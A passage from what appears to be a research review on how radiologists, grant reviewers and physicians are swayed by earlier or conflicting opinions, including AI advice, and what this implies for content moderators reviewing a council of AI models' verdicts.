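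The English results are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because most centres always used the same arrangement. First readers had no earlier opinion to copy, yet they also recalled fewer women where the second reader couldn't see their opinion (5.09% against 5.35%). This gap is more than half the size of the one among second readers, so some of that larger gap may reflect differences between centres. The overall recall rate showed a similar pattern within the six centres that used both arrangements.

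A colleague's reputation also seems to matter. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 screenings by 11 readers in the north-east of Scotland. The second reader could choose whether to look at the first reader's name and opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves, and less often with those who were less experienced (the correlation between agreement and the second reader's advantage in years was −0.40).

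This could mean that some pairs of readers have similar skills, but similar skills alone wouldn't explain why, for four of the ten readers that de Vries and colleagues could test, agreement with the same partners changed depending on who read first. The records didn't show who had looked at the first opinion. Greater agreement wasn't clearly associated with how many cancers a pair found. The researchers suggest that newly qualified readers could benefit from seeing an experienced colleague's view.

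These studies suggest that professionals can be influenced by another opinion despite their training and responsibility, so a moderator who sees the council's verdict first may provide a less independent check. The size of the effect may differ for moderators, because a model has no years of service and they would have to judge it by its brand or record. The models on a council also share many of their errors, whereas two radiologists who trained and worked separately can make different ones. If a moderator copies the models, the platform may lose the only reviewer whose mistakes would have been different.

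All these comparisons concern the effect of seeing one earlier opinion. The third reader is more like a moderator facing a split council, but none of the studies tested whether third readers decide better when they can see the conflicting opinions.

### Grant reviewers who see lower or higher scores

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested how experts respond to other people's judgments after recording their own. In two real competitions for medical research grants, 369 reviewers from seven universities scored 97 proposals on a scale of up to eight or nine points. The researchers then showed most reviewers an invented range of scores, such as "2–5", presented as coming from other reviewers, without names or reasons. Reviewers could then change their own scores. The few who saw only their own score again never changed it.

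Reviewers who did change their scores almost always moved towards the invented ones. The table shows the average change, compared with reviewers who saw a range that included their own score.

| Reviews compared | After lower scores | After higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | −0.76 points | +0.45 points |
| Reviews with a middling first score | −0.63 points | +0.56 points |
| The same middling reviews, allowing for the exact first score | −0.66 points | +0.50 points |

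Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism moves reviewers more than praise. The first row strongly supports this, but it compares different kinds of reviews. Reviewers whose first score was very high could see only lower or similar scores, and those whose first score was very low could see only higher or similar ones. The middling reviews provide a fairer test because those reviewers could have seen either higher or lower scores. Among them, the gap shrinks to 0.06 points, or 0.16 after allowing for the first score, and the published margins of error are wide enough that either gap could be due to chance. Lower scores may well influence reviewers more, but the experiment shows more clearly that reviewers moved in both directions.

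In the larger competition, reviewers also explained their decisions. When they had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments discussed the proposal's merits, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. The rest mostly expressed confidence in their own judgment or noted that others agreed. One reviewer lowered a score from 5 to 3, explaining that the applicants hadn't controlled for something that could distort their results. The researchers had made up the number that prompted the reviewer to look for this flaw, though the flaw may have been real.

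This bears on whether reviewers respond to reasons or vote counts. A bare dissent can make a professional re-examine the case and give a sensible reason for changing her mind, even if the dissent contained no information. A platform therefore can't take a moderator's good written explanation as proof that the dissent helped her.

The invented scores resembled an anonymous tally, and reviewers saw them after committing to a judgment, which is when some people recommend showing dissent. But reviewers thought the scores came from fellow scientists, and they might have credited those scientists with knowledge they wouldn't expect a model to have. Most reviewers judged only a few proposals, so they had no chance to learn that the scores were worthless. The study also had no correct answers, and reviewers saw a range of scores instead of a majority with a dissenter.

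The grant experiment and the English screening data hint that professionals react more strongly to a warning than to reassurance. If moderators do the same, a lone vote to remove a post would influence them more than a lone vote to leave it up. That would help with posts that may be threats, but not with posts where wrongful removal does more harm than wrongly leaving them up.

### Clinicians and conflicting AI advice

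*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) is closer to the council setting because the conflicting advice came from an AI. Physicians decided how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For some, the AI advice was a recommended treatment, while others saw several options to consider or options to avoid. Seven wrote that the advice encouraged them to think. One spent longer on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

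Six physicians, five of whom had seen several options to consider, described confusion or discomfort when the options conflicted. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The paper suggests that both displays of options took attention away from the patient, while a single recommendation may have left physicians more time to think about the case. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also found disagreement confusing, so professional knowledge doesn't seem to remove the problem.

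The physicians' complaint applies best to a 3 to 2 vote, because a 4 to 1 tally shows the moderator more clearly which answer has more support. But the physicians were describing how the advice felt, and people can dislike a display that improves their decisions. Their options also came from one AI, so they couldn't learn that one adviser was usually right about a particular kind of case.

Reactions to AI advice can also change over years of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their rate of disagreement with the AI fell substantially over the first two years and then levelled off. Those most inclined to disagree changed the most. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was reliable or started checking it less carefully, and the fall in disagreement alone can't show which.

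A one-hour experiment with moderators could give a misleading answer even if all of them were professionals. A dissent that makes them careful in their first week might have no effect after two years, or they might have learned by then to notice only the best model's dissents. A platform would have to repeat the comparison once moderators were used to the council.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) argues that when AI agents make incompatible claims about the same finding, clinicians should see the conflict and settle it themselves. It also warns clinicians not to trust an agent more because of a label such as "radiologist", unless its reasoning shows specialist knowledge. That warning seems sensible given the Scottish results, since people may give such a label some of the respect they give an experienced colleague. But the recommendation to show clinicians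 the conflict assumes that they will settle it well, and the Dutch third readers only partly did so.

Researchers could test whether the findings hold for professionals with a small change to existing studies. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, 13 clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from 100 images, and again three months later with help from AI. They saw the combined answer of five models, but not how far the models had disagreed. If the researchers had shown all five predictions to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, they could have estimated how seeing the disagreement affects professionals' decisions. They would have needed many more than 13 people to measure this effect precisely, and a mix of specialists and trainees in each group to see whether experience made a difference.
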